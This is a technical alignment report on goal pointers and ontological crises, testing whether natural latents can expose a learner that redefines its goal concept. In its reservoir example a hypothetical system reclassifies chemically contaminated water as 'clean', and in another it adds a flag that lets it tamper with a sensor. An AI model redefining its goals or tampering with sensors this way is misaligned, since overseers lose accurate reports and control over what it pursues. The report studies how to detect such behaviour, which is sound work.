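# Whether natural latents make a refined concept unique enough to expose redefinition

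## A goal tied to a concept that keeps changing

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One of its older problems concerns systems that keep learning. A system that plans ahead needs an internal model of its surroundings, and a goal about the outside world has to refer to something in that model, such as water or people. As the system learns, the model changes, and it may become unclear what the goal refers to. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, or the ontology identification problem (an ontology here is the set of things and states that a model contains). The system might work out a sensible new meaning for its goal, or it might end up with whichever meaning makes the goal easiest to meet. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two learners must share a concept, and the theorem suggests a way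 to tell these two outcomes apart.

### World models, latents and goal pointers

A world model, for Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, is an approximation, with a bounded error, of the probabilities that govern what happens next: if the environment is in state $s$ and the agent takes action $a$, how likely is state $s'$? They prove that an agent cannot be good at a wide range of goals without one. Their agents receive goals that chain together up to $n$ sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then alerting her, and succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. From the choices of such an agent alone, one can recover any transition probability $P$ to within

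$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. The branch it pursues is evidence of which branch is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give a close estimate of a transition's probability. If that probability is 50%, the choices of an optimal agent reveal it to within 0.1 for goals 51 steps deep and to within 0.05 for goals 201 steps deep. So more capable agents need more accurate models, and we should expect a capable agent's model to keep changing as the agent improves. However, the theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, and it doesn't determine which concepts the agent uses to make predictions.

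Those concepts matter because people can't directly observe most of what they care about. A latent is a variable in a model that the learner never observes directly but uses to explain what it does observe (the observables). Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) points out that even trees and cars are latents, since eyes only receive light, and argues that human values are mostly functions of latents. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. A latent feels like a pointer to something real to the person whose model contains it, but it may have no counterpart in the world or in anybody else's model, as might be the case for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

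Modellers add latents to simplify their models. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) compares two models of five correlated variables. One links every pair directly, and the other adds a single hidden cause that accounts for all the correlations. Depression may be a simplifying latent of this kind. People talk about it as one underlying thing, while many psychologists think it is a cluster of phenomena that reinforce each other. An AI system with the more detailed picture might have no variable for depression, so it isn't obvious how the system should help people who want to be rid of their depression, though convincing them that it has gone would be wrong.

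A goal pointer is a fixed link between a system's goal and the concept in its world model that the goal is about. Some researchers have proposed building one on purpose. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) discusses his own plan and a similar one by Wentworth for future general-purpose systems. Both plans are to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the trained system, make it the goal, and limit further changes to the system's desires while it keeps learning about the world. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his plan since publishing it in 2023, and he counts ontological crises among the main dangers of limiting those changes.

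### When the model improves

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can score any state of its model by looking at the atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, the agent predicts better but can no longer apply its scoring rule, because atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model and may not appear in it at all. De Blanc rejects defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, even though these stay the same when the model changes, because an input signal is only a proxy for what the builders want and the agent may seek to manipulate it.

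De Blanc's own approach is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. Let $U$ be the rule that scores old states, and let $\phi$ map each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then score a new state by translating it with $\phi$ and applying $U$ to the result. To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones, and picks the pair of maps that lets each model stand in for the other as well as possible. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly.

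De Blanc tried this method on an agent that believes its corridor has four places, when it actually has five. The agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end. In the best of ten runs, the new right end mapped to the old right end, the middle place split about evenly between the two old inner places, and the translated goal matched common sense. This is encouraging, but the case is easy because the agent can see when it is standing at an end, so its sensors already pick out what the goal is about. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models.

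Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of alignment, takes a harder case: an agent with vast computing power whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond has a seemingly precise definition, the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the builders may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even if they do, they may not know where to find it in the agent's learned model. Suppose they let the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms, and it then finds evidence of nuclear physics. The sensible conclusion would be that a carbon atom had a nucleus with six protons all along, but the agent can't consider a universe where that is true. Its simplest available explanation is a giant computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results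 to the agent's camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and nobody knows what that would look like from here.

Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. The article predicts that a real system will run into the problem long before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the difficulty comes from writing a goal by hand into a fixed model. He argued that if a system learned from data what a programmer is, it can reuse that method under a new physical theory, and its beliefs about what the word refers to will probably adjust. That seems right for many cases. But the learner is then doing the reinterpreting, and a learner with a goal can gain more from some interpretations than from others.

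### Refinement and redefinition

In this report, a change to a concept is a refinement if the learner makes it because it now models the world better, and a redefinition if the learner makes it because the new reading makes its goal easier to satisfy. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) draws nearly the same distinction, between representation drift and representation hacking. Representation drift comes with ordinary learning, as when someone decides that cows belong among pets and deserve the same protection. Representation hacking is a deliberate change that makes goals seem fulfilled. For example, an agent that values bunnies might simulate them because real ones need somewhere to live.

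The word "deliberate" makes hacking a bit narrower than redefinition, because a learner could adopt a convenient reading without planning to, for instance if its training happened to reward convenient readings. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has learned something or cheated. For example, one of the cases that Herd and colleagues classify as drift is an agent that sets out to make people happy and concludes, as its understanding grows, that it should force heroin on them.

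Whether a concept has changed and whether the change was legitimate are separate questions. An inspector who can look inside the system can answer the first by comparing the concept before and after. Legitimacy depends on the reason for the change, which a comparison doesn't reveal. A concept that stays the same can also be a problem. The diamond agent that only considers classical atoms goes wrong because it never changes its concept of carbon.

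The facts may not always settle whether a change to a concept is legitimate. A diamond maximiser that has learned about neutrons will come across carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares asking whether carbon-14 counts to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree on every fact about the chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the animal. Analysing a concept in more detail can force a choice about values that nobody had to make before. Arbital's research agenda includes one partial safeguard, an agent that treats the boundary of its concept as a historical fact, so that its later decisions can't move the boundary.

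Demski treats ontology mismatch as mostly independent of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward or with people's values to make them easier to satisfy. Redefinition shares features of both, because the improved model allows several readings of the goal and the learner picks the one that is easiest to satisfy.

### A reservoir with two test panels

In a small numerical example, a system has to keep a reservoir "clean". It learns about the water from two test panels, whose reports are the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each panel shows clean or contaminated, with probability 1/2 each, and the two panels always agree. Each report also ends in a digit that comes from noise in the panel's electronics. The digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is independent of the water and the other panel. The system explains the agreement between the panels by a latent, the condition of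 the water, and its goal pointer links the goal to the value "clean".

Later the operators install better panels, which split "contaminated" into "bacterial" and "chemical", with probability 1/4 each. The system could keep "clean" as it was and recognise two kinds of contamination. But if bacteria are cheap to kill and chemicals are expensive to remove, it would be tempting to redefine "clean" as "not bacterial". The reservoir would then count as clean three-quarters of the time, up from half, before the system had done anything.

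| Water | Probability | Old concept | Refined concept | Self-serving reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contaminant | 1/2 | clean | clean | clean |
| Bacteria | 1/4 | contaminated | bacterial | not clean |
| Chemicals | 1/4 | contaminated | chemical | clean |

"Clean" is a loaded word. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an essay about which example concepts a theory of this kind should handle, lists "contamination" among the concepts whose definitions include a judgment of good or bad. No chemical analysis can decide some borderline cases, but water full of chemicals isn't one of them, since the old panels reported it as contaminated all along.

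### Measuring concepts in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ it is

$$H(X)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)},$$

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. The old clean-or-contaminated verdict has an entropy of 1 bit. The refined three-way verdict has $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot2=1.5$ bits. The self-serving reading, with its lopsided split of three-quarters to one-quarter, has about 0.81. The noise digit adds 1 bit to each panel's report, so an old panel's full report has 2 bits and a new panel's has 2.5.

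Conditional entropy, $H(Y\mid X)$, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. It is zero exactly when $X$ determines $Y$. The report from either old panel determines the old verdict, so $H(\text{verdict}\mid X_1)=0$. Learning the verdict still leaves 1 bit of the report unknown, the noise digit.

Another way to compare concepts is to measure how uncertain someone would be about the refined verdict if they knew only the old one. Half the time the old verdict is "clean", and there is no uncertainty left. The other half it is "contaminated", and one bit of uncertainty remains about whether the contamination is bacterial or chemical. The average is 0.5 bits. The same calculation gives 0.5 bits for the self-serving reading, so by this measure the honest concept and the self-serving one have moved equally far from the old one.

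The other direction does separate them. The refined concept determines the old verdict completely, while the self-serving reading leaves about 0.69 bits of it unknown. But requiring that the old concept stay recoverable from the new one would be too strict. Better panels might have shown that many of the old "contaminated" reports came from harmless algae, and a learner that then moved algae to "clean" would lose the old boundary for a good reason.

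Mutual information, $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$, is the number of bits two variables share. An old panel's report has 2 bits of entropy. Once the other old panel's report is known, only the 1-bit noise digit is uncertain, so the two panels share 1 bit. The new panels share 1.5 bits.

The last measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two sets of probabilities:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

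The divergence is the average penalty, in bits, for using the probabilities $Q$ when the true ones are $P$. Suppose a model treats the old panels as independent and gives probability 1/4 to each of the four possible pairs of verdicts. Only two pairs ever occur, both clean and both contaminated, each with probability 1/2. The model gives each of these half the probability it should, so the divergence is 1 bit. This equals the mutual information between the panels, because mutual information is the divergence between the true joint probabilities and the ones that would hold if the variables were independent. De Blanc used sums of such divergences to choose his translation between the two corridors.

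### The proposed test

Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures, a worry Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. For example, one model of the reservoir might explain the panels' agreement by the condition of the water, while another might treat the first panel's whole report, noise included, as the cause of the second panel's verdict. No reading from the panels would tell the two models apart.

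The proposed test relies on natural latents, which remove this freedom. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if the observables are independent of one another given the latent (mediation) and each observable alone is enough to determine it (redundancy). They prove that if two learners assign the same probabilities to the observables, any natural latents they have over those observables are isomorphic, meaning that each is a function of the other and they carry the same information. An inspector would check the concept that the goal points to against both conditions before and after the model improves, each time using the observables that the system has at that point. A refined concept that met both conditions would have to carry the same information as any other natural latent over the same observables. A self-serving reading that carried different information would have to violate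 mediation or redundancy, and the inspector could measure the size of the violation in bits.

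## The uniqueness theorem and its proof

Wentworth and Lorell call their two learners Alice and Bob. Each has a model with its own latents, but both models assign the same probabilities to the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers. All she knows about Bob's latent is that it accounts for all of the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If hers does too, she has the guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

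### Mediation and redundancy

A latent $M$ mediates between two observables if

$$P(X_1,X_2,M)=P(M)\,P(X_1\mid M)\,P(X_2\mid M).$$

Repeated rolls of a die with an unknown bias are the standard example. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they are evidence about the bias, so someone who knew the bias could ignore them. Because the probabilities come from the learner's own model, mediation depends on how the learner explains its data, and a latent can mediate even if nothing in the world corresponds to it.

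Latents rarely meet this condition exactly. The approximation error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sides of the equation,

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}}=D_{KL}\big(P(X_1,X_2,M)\,\big\|\,P(M)\,P(X_1\mid M)\,P(X_2\mid M)\big),$$

which equals $I(X_1;X_2\mid M)$, the number of bits that the observables still share once one knows $M$.

A latent $R$ is redundant if $R=f_1(X_1)$ and $R=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. For example, the colour of a bike is redundant over small patches of a picture of it, as long as every patch shows the colour. The approximation error for each observable $X_i$ is $H(R\mid X_i)$.

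The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Because molecular motion is chaotic, someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by looking at the other, so the temperature also mediates. The two observables can also be the states of one system at two different times. If part of the state almost never changes over that period and the rest gets thoroughly mixed, the unchanging part is approximately a natural latent between the two times.

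The die is a harder case because whether its bias is redundant depends on how the rolls are grouped. If each of 1,000 rolls is a separate observable, redundancy as defined above fails badly, because a single roll is weak evidence about the bias. But if the first 500 rolls are one observable and the last 500 are the other, either batch gives a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the two batches, though they also count the 1,000 separate rolls as an approximate example of redundancy because any 999 of them give about the same estimate. That argument fits the looser definition in an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, which only required that one could drop any single observable without losing information about the latent.

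Even two large batches don't determine the exact bias, so the latent has to be a rounded version of it. Coarser rounding makes the latent easier to recover from either batch but leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained.

The old reservoir panels, with their matching verdicts and random digits, are a case that one can work out exactly.

| Latent over the old panels | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, panel 1 (bits) | Redundancy error, panel 2 (bits) |
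|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-or-contaminated verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel 1's whole report | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Panel 1's digit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the verdict is a natural latent. Panel 1's whole report explains the agreement between the panels, but it includes a digit that can't be recovered from panel 2's report. A constant can be recovered from either report but doesn't explain the agreement. The verdict qualifies because both reports share it with certainty and are independent apart from it. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the observables have this structure, which many pairs lack.

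### A mediator determines anything redundant

The first theorem is that if $M$ mediates between the observables and $R$ is redundant over them, then $M$ determines $R$. Intuitively, $M$ is like a pipe between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and any information that appears at both ends must have gone through it.

The exact proof is short. Fix some value $m$ of the mediator. Given $m$, the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent as well. But both of these are equal to $R$, so $R$ is independent of itself. For any value $r$, this means that

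$$P(R=r\mid m)=P\big(f_1(X_1)=r \text{ and } f_2(X_2)=r\mid m\big)=P(R=r\mid m)^2.$$

The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. So once $M$ has the value $m$, one value of $R$ is certain and the others are impossible. Therefore $H(R\mid M)=0$.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

$$H(R\mid M)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{med}}+H(R\mid X_1)+H(R\mid X_2).$$

To see why, split the uncertainty about $R$ into the part that $X_1$ would resolve and the part that it wouldn't:

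$$H(R\mid M)=I(R;X_1\mid M)+H(R\mid M,X_1).$$

The last term is at most $H(R\mid X_1)$, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. For the other term, $X_1$ can't share more with $R$ than it shares with $R$ and $X_2$ together, so

$$I(R;X_1\mid M)\;\le\; I(X_2;X_1\mid M)+I(R;X_1\mid M,X_2)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{med}}+H(R\mid X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams, using a rule they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. If $X$ determines $Y$ to within $\epsilon$ bits, then attaching a copy of $Y$ to $X$ in any diagram that contains $X$ increases the diagram's error by at most $\epsilon$. The proof starts with the diagram in which $M$ explains $X_1$ and $X_2$, attaches one copy of $R$ to $X_1$ and another to $X_2$, and then deletes the observables. The remaining diagram has $M$ as the only link between two copies of $R$, and its error is $H(R\mid M)$. *(Approximately)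 Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) introduced this argument, which is shorter than the original proof and gives better bounds.

The 2024 post leaves open whether a low $H(R\mid M)$ means that some function of $M$ equals $R$ with high probability. A standard inequality shows that it does. The best guess at $R$ from $M$ is wrong with a probability of at most half of $H(R\mid M)$ in bits, so 0.1 bits of uncertainty means at most a 5% chance of error. However, $H(R\mid M)$ is an average, so it can be low even when rare errors are serious. Suppose two clean-or-contaminated verdicts differ at random in one case out of a thousand. Each then leaves only about 0.011 bits of the other unknown, however harmful those disagreements are. An inspector who accepts any small error would therefore accept some rare but important disagreements.

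### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin, and she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are the observables, the coin's bias is the mediator, and the median of the first batch is the redundant latent.

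Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so that error is also zero. The second batch leaves some doubt about the first batch's median, because a nearly fair coin might come up mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. Averaged over everything Carol might see, this uncertainty is 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of that is 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit.

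With 0.058 for both redundancy errors, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within $2\times0.058\approx0.12$ bits. Because the first batch's error is zero, we can tighten the bound to 0.058 bits, a step Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here.

The median isn't a natural latent, though. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them. The exact number of heads in both batches combined is a worse choice. Anyone who knows this total and has seen the first batch can subtract to find how many heads are in the second. Given the total, the batches share about 5 bits, more than they shared to begin with. The total also fails redundancy, since neither batch alone determines it.

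In December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell made the same point about the average frequencies of a die's rolls and warned that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve it. An estimate has to be rough enough that any single batch of rolls could provide it. This is a problem for the proposed test, because a learner could replace a rough estimate with an exact count for innocent reasons, and the new concept would violate both conditions.

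### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the first theorem applies to it in two ways. Any other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines any other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent.

In the gas, one possible mediator is the temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll. Another is the complete microscopic state of one chunk. Both contain enough to calculate the temperature, plus information that the chunks don't share. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is a redundant latent, since one can read it off the temperature. A mediator must include everything the chunks share, though it may include more, and a redundant latent can include only some or all of what they share, so the temperature meets both requirements.

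If Alice's latent $A$ and Bob's latent $B$ are both natural, each determines the other, so they are isomorphic. With approximation errors, the bounds are

$$H(A\mid B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}(B)+H(A\mid X_1)+H(A\mid X_2),$$

$$H(B\mid A)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}(A)+H(B\mid X_1)+H(B\mid X_2).$$

The first bound depends on how well Bob's latent mediates and how redundant Alice's is. So an inspector could recover a human's redundant concept from a machine's latent that mediates, even if that latent contained much more. But for the two concepts to be the same, the mediation and redundancy errors of both latents must be small.

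*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* derives uniqueness from minimality alone. A smallest mediator is a function of every mediator, so if two latents are both smallest mediators, each is a function of the other. ("Redund" is Wentworth and Lorell's term for a redundant latent.)

Wentworth and Lorell think these properties would lead many kinds of learner to use natural latents. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel would benefit from sending the smallest mediator through it. A system that has to keep working when individual inputs fail would benefit from tracking information available from several of them. This is a plausible intuition about what training tends to favour, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular system has a natural latent inside it.

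### Why no weaker condition is enough

The second theorem is the converse. If Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every mediator Bob might choose, then it must also be redundant, and hence natural.

Bob has two choices of latent that matter for the proof. He could use $X_1$, which is a mediator because seeing $X_1$ a second time adds no information about $X_2$. For Alice's guarantee to hold, her latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. If Alice only asks for her latent to be determined to within $\epsilon$ bits, the same argument shows that each redundancy error is at most $\epsilon$.

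The assumption that Alice's own latent mediates is necessary. A constant is a function of anything Bob could use, so it translates perfectly, but it is useless as a concept.

The proof relies on cases where the learner uses a whole observable as its latent, which arguably no sensible learner would do. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the most general ones in the absence of further constraints, and a weaker condition might be enough if we knew more about how Bob's model worked. But an inspector worried about self-serving concepts can't assume that the learner will choose sensibly. The reservoir model that treated the first panel's whole report as a cause made a similar choice.

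The guarantee covers every mediator, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to check whether a concept will survive the next theory. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory has latents that explain all the interactions between those parts, any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents.

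### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must have the same observables and make exactly the same predictions about them. They may disagree about everything else, so the theorem can apply to a small part of two very different world models. The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but a later counterexample shows that a slight difference between the learners' predictions can break the result.

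They must also divide the data into observables in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture $X_1$ and $X_2$ as separated in space or time, but the mathematics allows any division, and the choice can change which concepts are natural. For example, someone could regroup the data from the old panels so that $X_1$ is the pair of verdicts and $X_2$ is the pair of digits. The verdicts are independent of the digits, so the natural latent over this division is a constant, and "clean" is no longer natural even though the data are the same. Naturalness is therefore a property of a concept together with a particular division of the data.

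Finally, Bob's latent has to mediate. In some models, such as Demski's, where every pair of variables is directly linked, the observables affect each other and there is no separate latent behind them. Alice's latent would still be a function of the observables, but redundancy already implies that, and it wouldn't show that Bob had her concept. Bob's mediator might also be a bundle of many internal variables. The theorem guarantees that the bundle as a whole determines Alice's latent, but it doesn't locate her concept within it.

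The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the function is easy to compute. A reviewer of the December 2023 post considers a learner with so much computing power that it replaces "tree" with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The catalogue still contains all the information about trees, so the theorems still apply, but that information may be hard to access. The reviewer thinks this matters little for communication and more for people who want to read concepts out of a trained network.

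### Matching the labels

Isomorphic latents can label the same information differently. Alice might record temperature in Celsius and Bob in Fahrenheit, or Bob might use a scrambled code in which neighbouring temperatures have unrelated labels. If Alice's latent for water quality has the values "clean" and "contaminated" and Bob's has 0 and 1, there are two ways to pair them, and isomorphism alone doesn't determine which is right. A system whose goal pointer picked out the wrong value would try to keep the water contaminated.

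Bob can use the shared observables to work out which of his latent's values match Alice's. In the March 2025 version, Wentworth and Lorell treat a latent as defined by the probabilities $P(\text{latent}\mid X)$, which give the chance of each value of the latent for every possible set of observations. Bob can add Alice's latent to his own model by copying these probabilities, then calculate how often each of her values occurs together with each of his. In the reservoir, her "clean" always occurs when the panels report clean water, so if his 0 always occurs then too, 0 means clean.

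This procedure has one gap if latents can contain random noise. Alice and Bob agree on the observables and have each defined a latent in terms of them, but the two latents could still be linked in some other way. For example, one bit of Alice's latent could record whether a random bit in Bob's latent matches a bit of the data. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) rules this out by assuming that two learners study the same spreadsheet and develop their models independently, so the data are the only connection between them. Alternatively, Alice can resample her latent from $P(\text{latent}\mid X)$ using new random numbers, which removes any hidden link to Bob's.

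Noise also interferes with uniqueness. Under the looser definition that Wentworth and Lorell used in 2023, a coin's bias was a natural latent over its flips, and so was the bias together with the amount of rain in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. Both carry the same information about the coin, but nobody could work out the rainfall from the bias, so the two latents aren't isomorphic. In June 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that natural latents are approximately isomorphic if the observables nearly determine them. The September 2025 paper builds this condition into its definition of redundancy, so its theorem needs no assumption about how the two latents are linked. A latent that is a function of $X_1$ has no noise of its own, and once Alice and Bob agree on the observables, there is only one way for their latents to correspond. However, the theorem doesn't cover noisy latents, and it took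 further work to find out how closely a strict latent can approximate a noisy one.

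## Testing one learner's concept before and after refinement

The uniqueness theorem compares two learners at one time, but a goal pointer requires comparing one learner at two times. The same mathematics applies if Alice is the reservoir system before the operators replace the panels and Bob is the same system afterwards. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, an essay on why agents favour some concepts over others, lists this kind of comparison over time among the reasons to want concepts that translate well. Under its "Correspondence Principle", an agent benefits from building its world model and goals around representations that keep working as it learns more.

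The later system has data that the earlier one never had, but the theorem only requires the two models to agree about the observables in question. So we can compare them on the reports the old panels would give, even though the later model also predicts more detailed ones. The reservoir calculations in this section are original to this report.

### The new panels

Let $T$ be the water's type (clean, bacterial or chemical), $C$ the old concept (clean or contaminated) and $R$ the self-serving reading, under which water is clean unless it contains bacteria. Each new panel reports $T$ followed by a random digit, so $T$ is a natural latent over the new panels for the same reason that the verdict was one over the old panels. Any other natural latent over the new panels must carry the same 1.5 bits.

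$C$ and $R$ each merge two of $T$'s values, so both are coarsenings of $T$. A panel that determines $T$ also determines every coarsening of it, so $C$ and $R$ have zero redundancy error. Their mediation errors are positive because the panels still share whatever information about $T$ the coarsening leaves out. For $C$, that is 0.5 bits. $R$ is "clean" three-quarters of the time, and in those cases both panels still determine whether the water is really clean or full of chemicals. The odds are two to one, which is 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so the mediation error for $R$ is three-quarters of that, or 0.69 bits.

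| Latent over the new panels | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, panel 1 (bits) | Redundancy error, panel 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way type $T$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old concept $C$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-serving reading $R$ | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| $T$ plus panel 1's digit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row describes a concept with a private flag. Suppose the system adds panel 1's digit to its concept of the water as this flag, and its goal then counts water as clean whenever the digit is 1. The system could satisfy the goal by tampering with that panel's electronics. Panel 2 contains no information about the flag, so the concept fails redundancy by one bit.

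Redundancy doesn't reveal $R$, because both panels register the difference between bacterial water and the rest. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal introduction to the theorem, describes a similar case in which someone looking inside a neural network might find a redundant variable that encodes only how often a die lands on 1 or 2. The die's full bias gives the rate for every face. Any coarsening of a natural latent satisfies the redundancy condition, including coarsenings that nobody would want as a goal.

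Mediation does reveal $R$, but it also flags $C$, the concept that the goal was about from the start. $C$ has the smaller error here, but that depends on how common each type of water is. In a dirtier reservoir, with bacteria half the time and clean water and chemicals a quarter of the time each, the two errors would swap, to 0.69 bits for $C$ and 0.5 bits for $R$.

The test as first proposed checks a concept against whatever observables the system has at the time, so it would penalise a system for keeping its original goal. Naturalness identifies $T$ as the variable that explains the new reports, but it doesn't determine which grouping of $T$'s values the goal is about.

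### The old panels

The inspector also knows that the goal was about $C$ at a time when $C$ was natural. Replacing "bacterial" and "chemical" with "contaminated" in a new report gives what an old panel would have shown, so the inspector can check how well each new concept explains the old kind of report. The new model makes the same predictions for those reports as the old model, as the theorem requires.

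Over the old panels, $C$ is as natural as before. $T$ is no longer natural, because an old panel that shows "contaminated" doesn't reveal the kind of contamination, which gives a redundancy error of 0.5 bits. But $T$ still mediates between the old panels, because the type of water determines both verdicts and only the independent digits are left to vary. A mediator determines every redundant latent, so $T$ determines $C$.

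$R$ doesn't mediate, because when $R$ is "clean", the old panels could both show clean or both show contaminated, and their agreement is still unexplained. The mediation error is 0.69 bits, and $R$ also leaves 0.69 bits of $C$ unknown.

| Concept after the change | Mediation error over the old panels (bits) | Uncertainty left about $C$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way type $T$ | 0 | 0 |
| Old concept $C$, kept as it was | 0 | 0 |
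| Self-serving reading $R$ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| $T$ plus panel 1's digit | 0 | 0 |
| $C$ plus whether the two digits match | 1 | 0 |
| A constant | 1 | 1 |

This suggests a better test, which is to require that a refined concept still mediate between the old observables. $T$ and $C$ pass this test, but $R$ fails. The private flag also passes, but it isn't redundant over the new panels, so the inspector should still check for redundancy there. Together, the two checks give the right answer for the first four rows of the table.

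The fifth row is a false alarm. The new concept contains all of $C$, but it also records whether the two digits match, perhaps to monitor the electronics. Someone who knows that the digits match can work out one from the other, so the concept adds a dependence between the panels and fails mediation by 1 bit. It also fails redundancy, since neither panel alone shows whether the digits match. If $C$ is exactly redundant, the mediation error is only an upper limit on how much of $C$ the new concept has lost. An inspector who finds a large error should therefore calculate the loss directly, as in the right-hand column, before concluding that anything is wrong.

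The inspector can easily calculate the loss without the theorem, but the theorem gives a reason to expect the loss to be zero, since whatever explains the old panels' agreement must contain $C$. So if the system still explains its old data but the concept behind its goal has lost part of $C$, the missing information is still in the model and the goal no longer uses it.

Philosophers of science face a similar question about old theories. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, argues that we should judge whether a term in physics refers by asking whether we can specify its referent within the limited range where the theory is accurate. The old panels correspond to that limited range. The inspector has to hold them fixed, because a learner that chose its own observables could choose ones that suited it. A real learner will also have improved its predictions about the old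 reports, so the two models will no longer agree exactly and the theorem's guarantee will be weaker.

### Which values the goal favours

Both conditions apply to variables, but a goal also ranks a variable's values. *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) argues that learning to predict the world can't settle this ranking, because prediction "constrains what will happen, not what counts". Its example is a goal someone might have stated in 1950, to cure cancer. Biologists have since found that cancer is hundreds of distinct diseases, and the original goal doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other.

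The reservoir example shows how much redefinition this allows. If the goal is written as a score for each type of water, the correct scores are 1 for clean and 0 for both bacterial and chemical, while $R$ gives chemical water a 1. If the system instead gives chemical water 0.9, the three types have three different scores, so the score carries exactly the same information as $T$. It is natural over the new panels and mediates over the old ones, and every error is zero. But the system's average score has risen from 0.5 to 0.725 before it has done anything to the water, close to the 0.75 it would get from $R$.

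*Technical model refinement formalism* has a condition that would rule this out. It defines a refinement as a new model that predicts at least as well as the old one, together with a map $q$ from states of the new model to the old states they correspond to. If $U$ is the old scoring rule, a new rule $U'$ is a "refactoring" of it when

$$U'(s')=U(q(s'))$$

for every new state $s'$ that has an old counterpart. In the reservoir, $q$ sends both bacterial and chemical water to "contaminated", which scored 0, so both must still score 0. This is close to de Blanc's method of translating new states into old ones, except that each new state has a single translation instead of a spread of probabilities.

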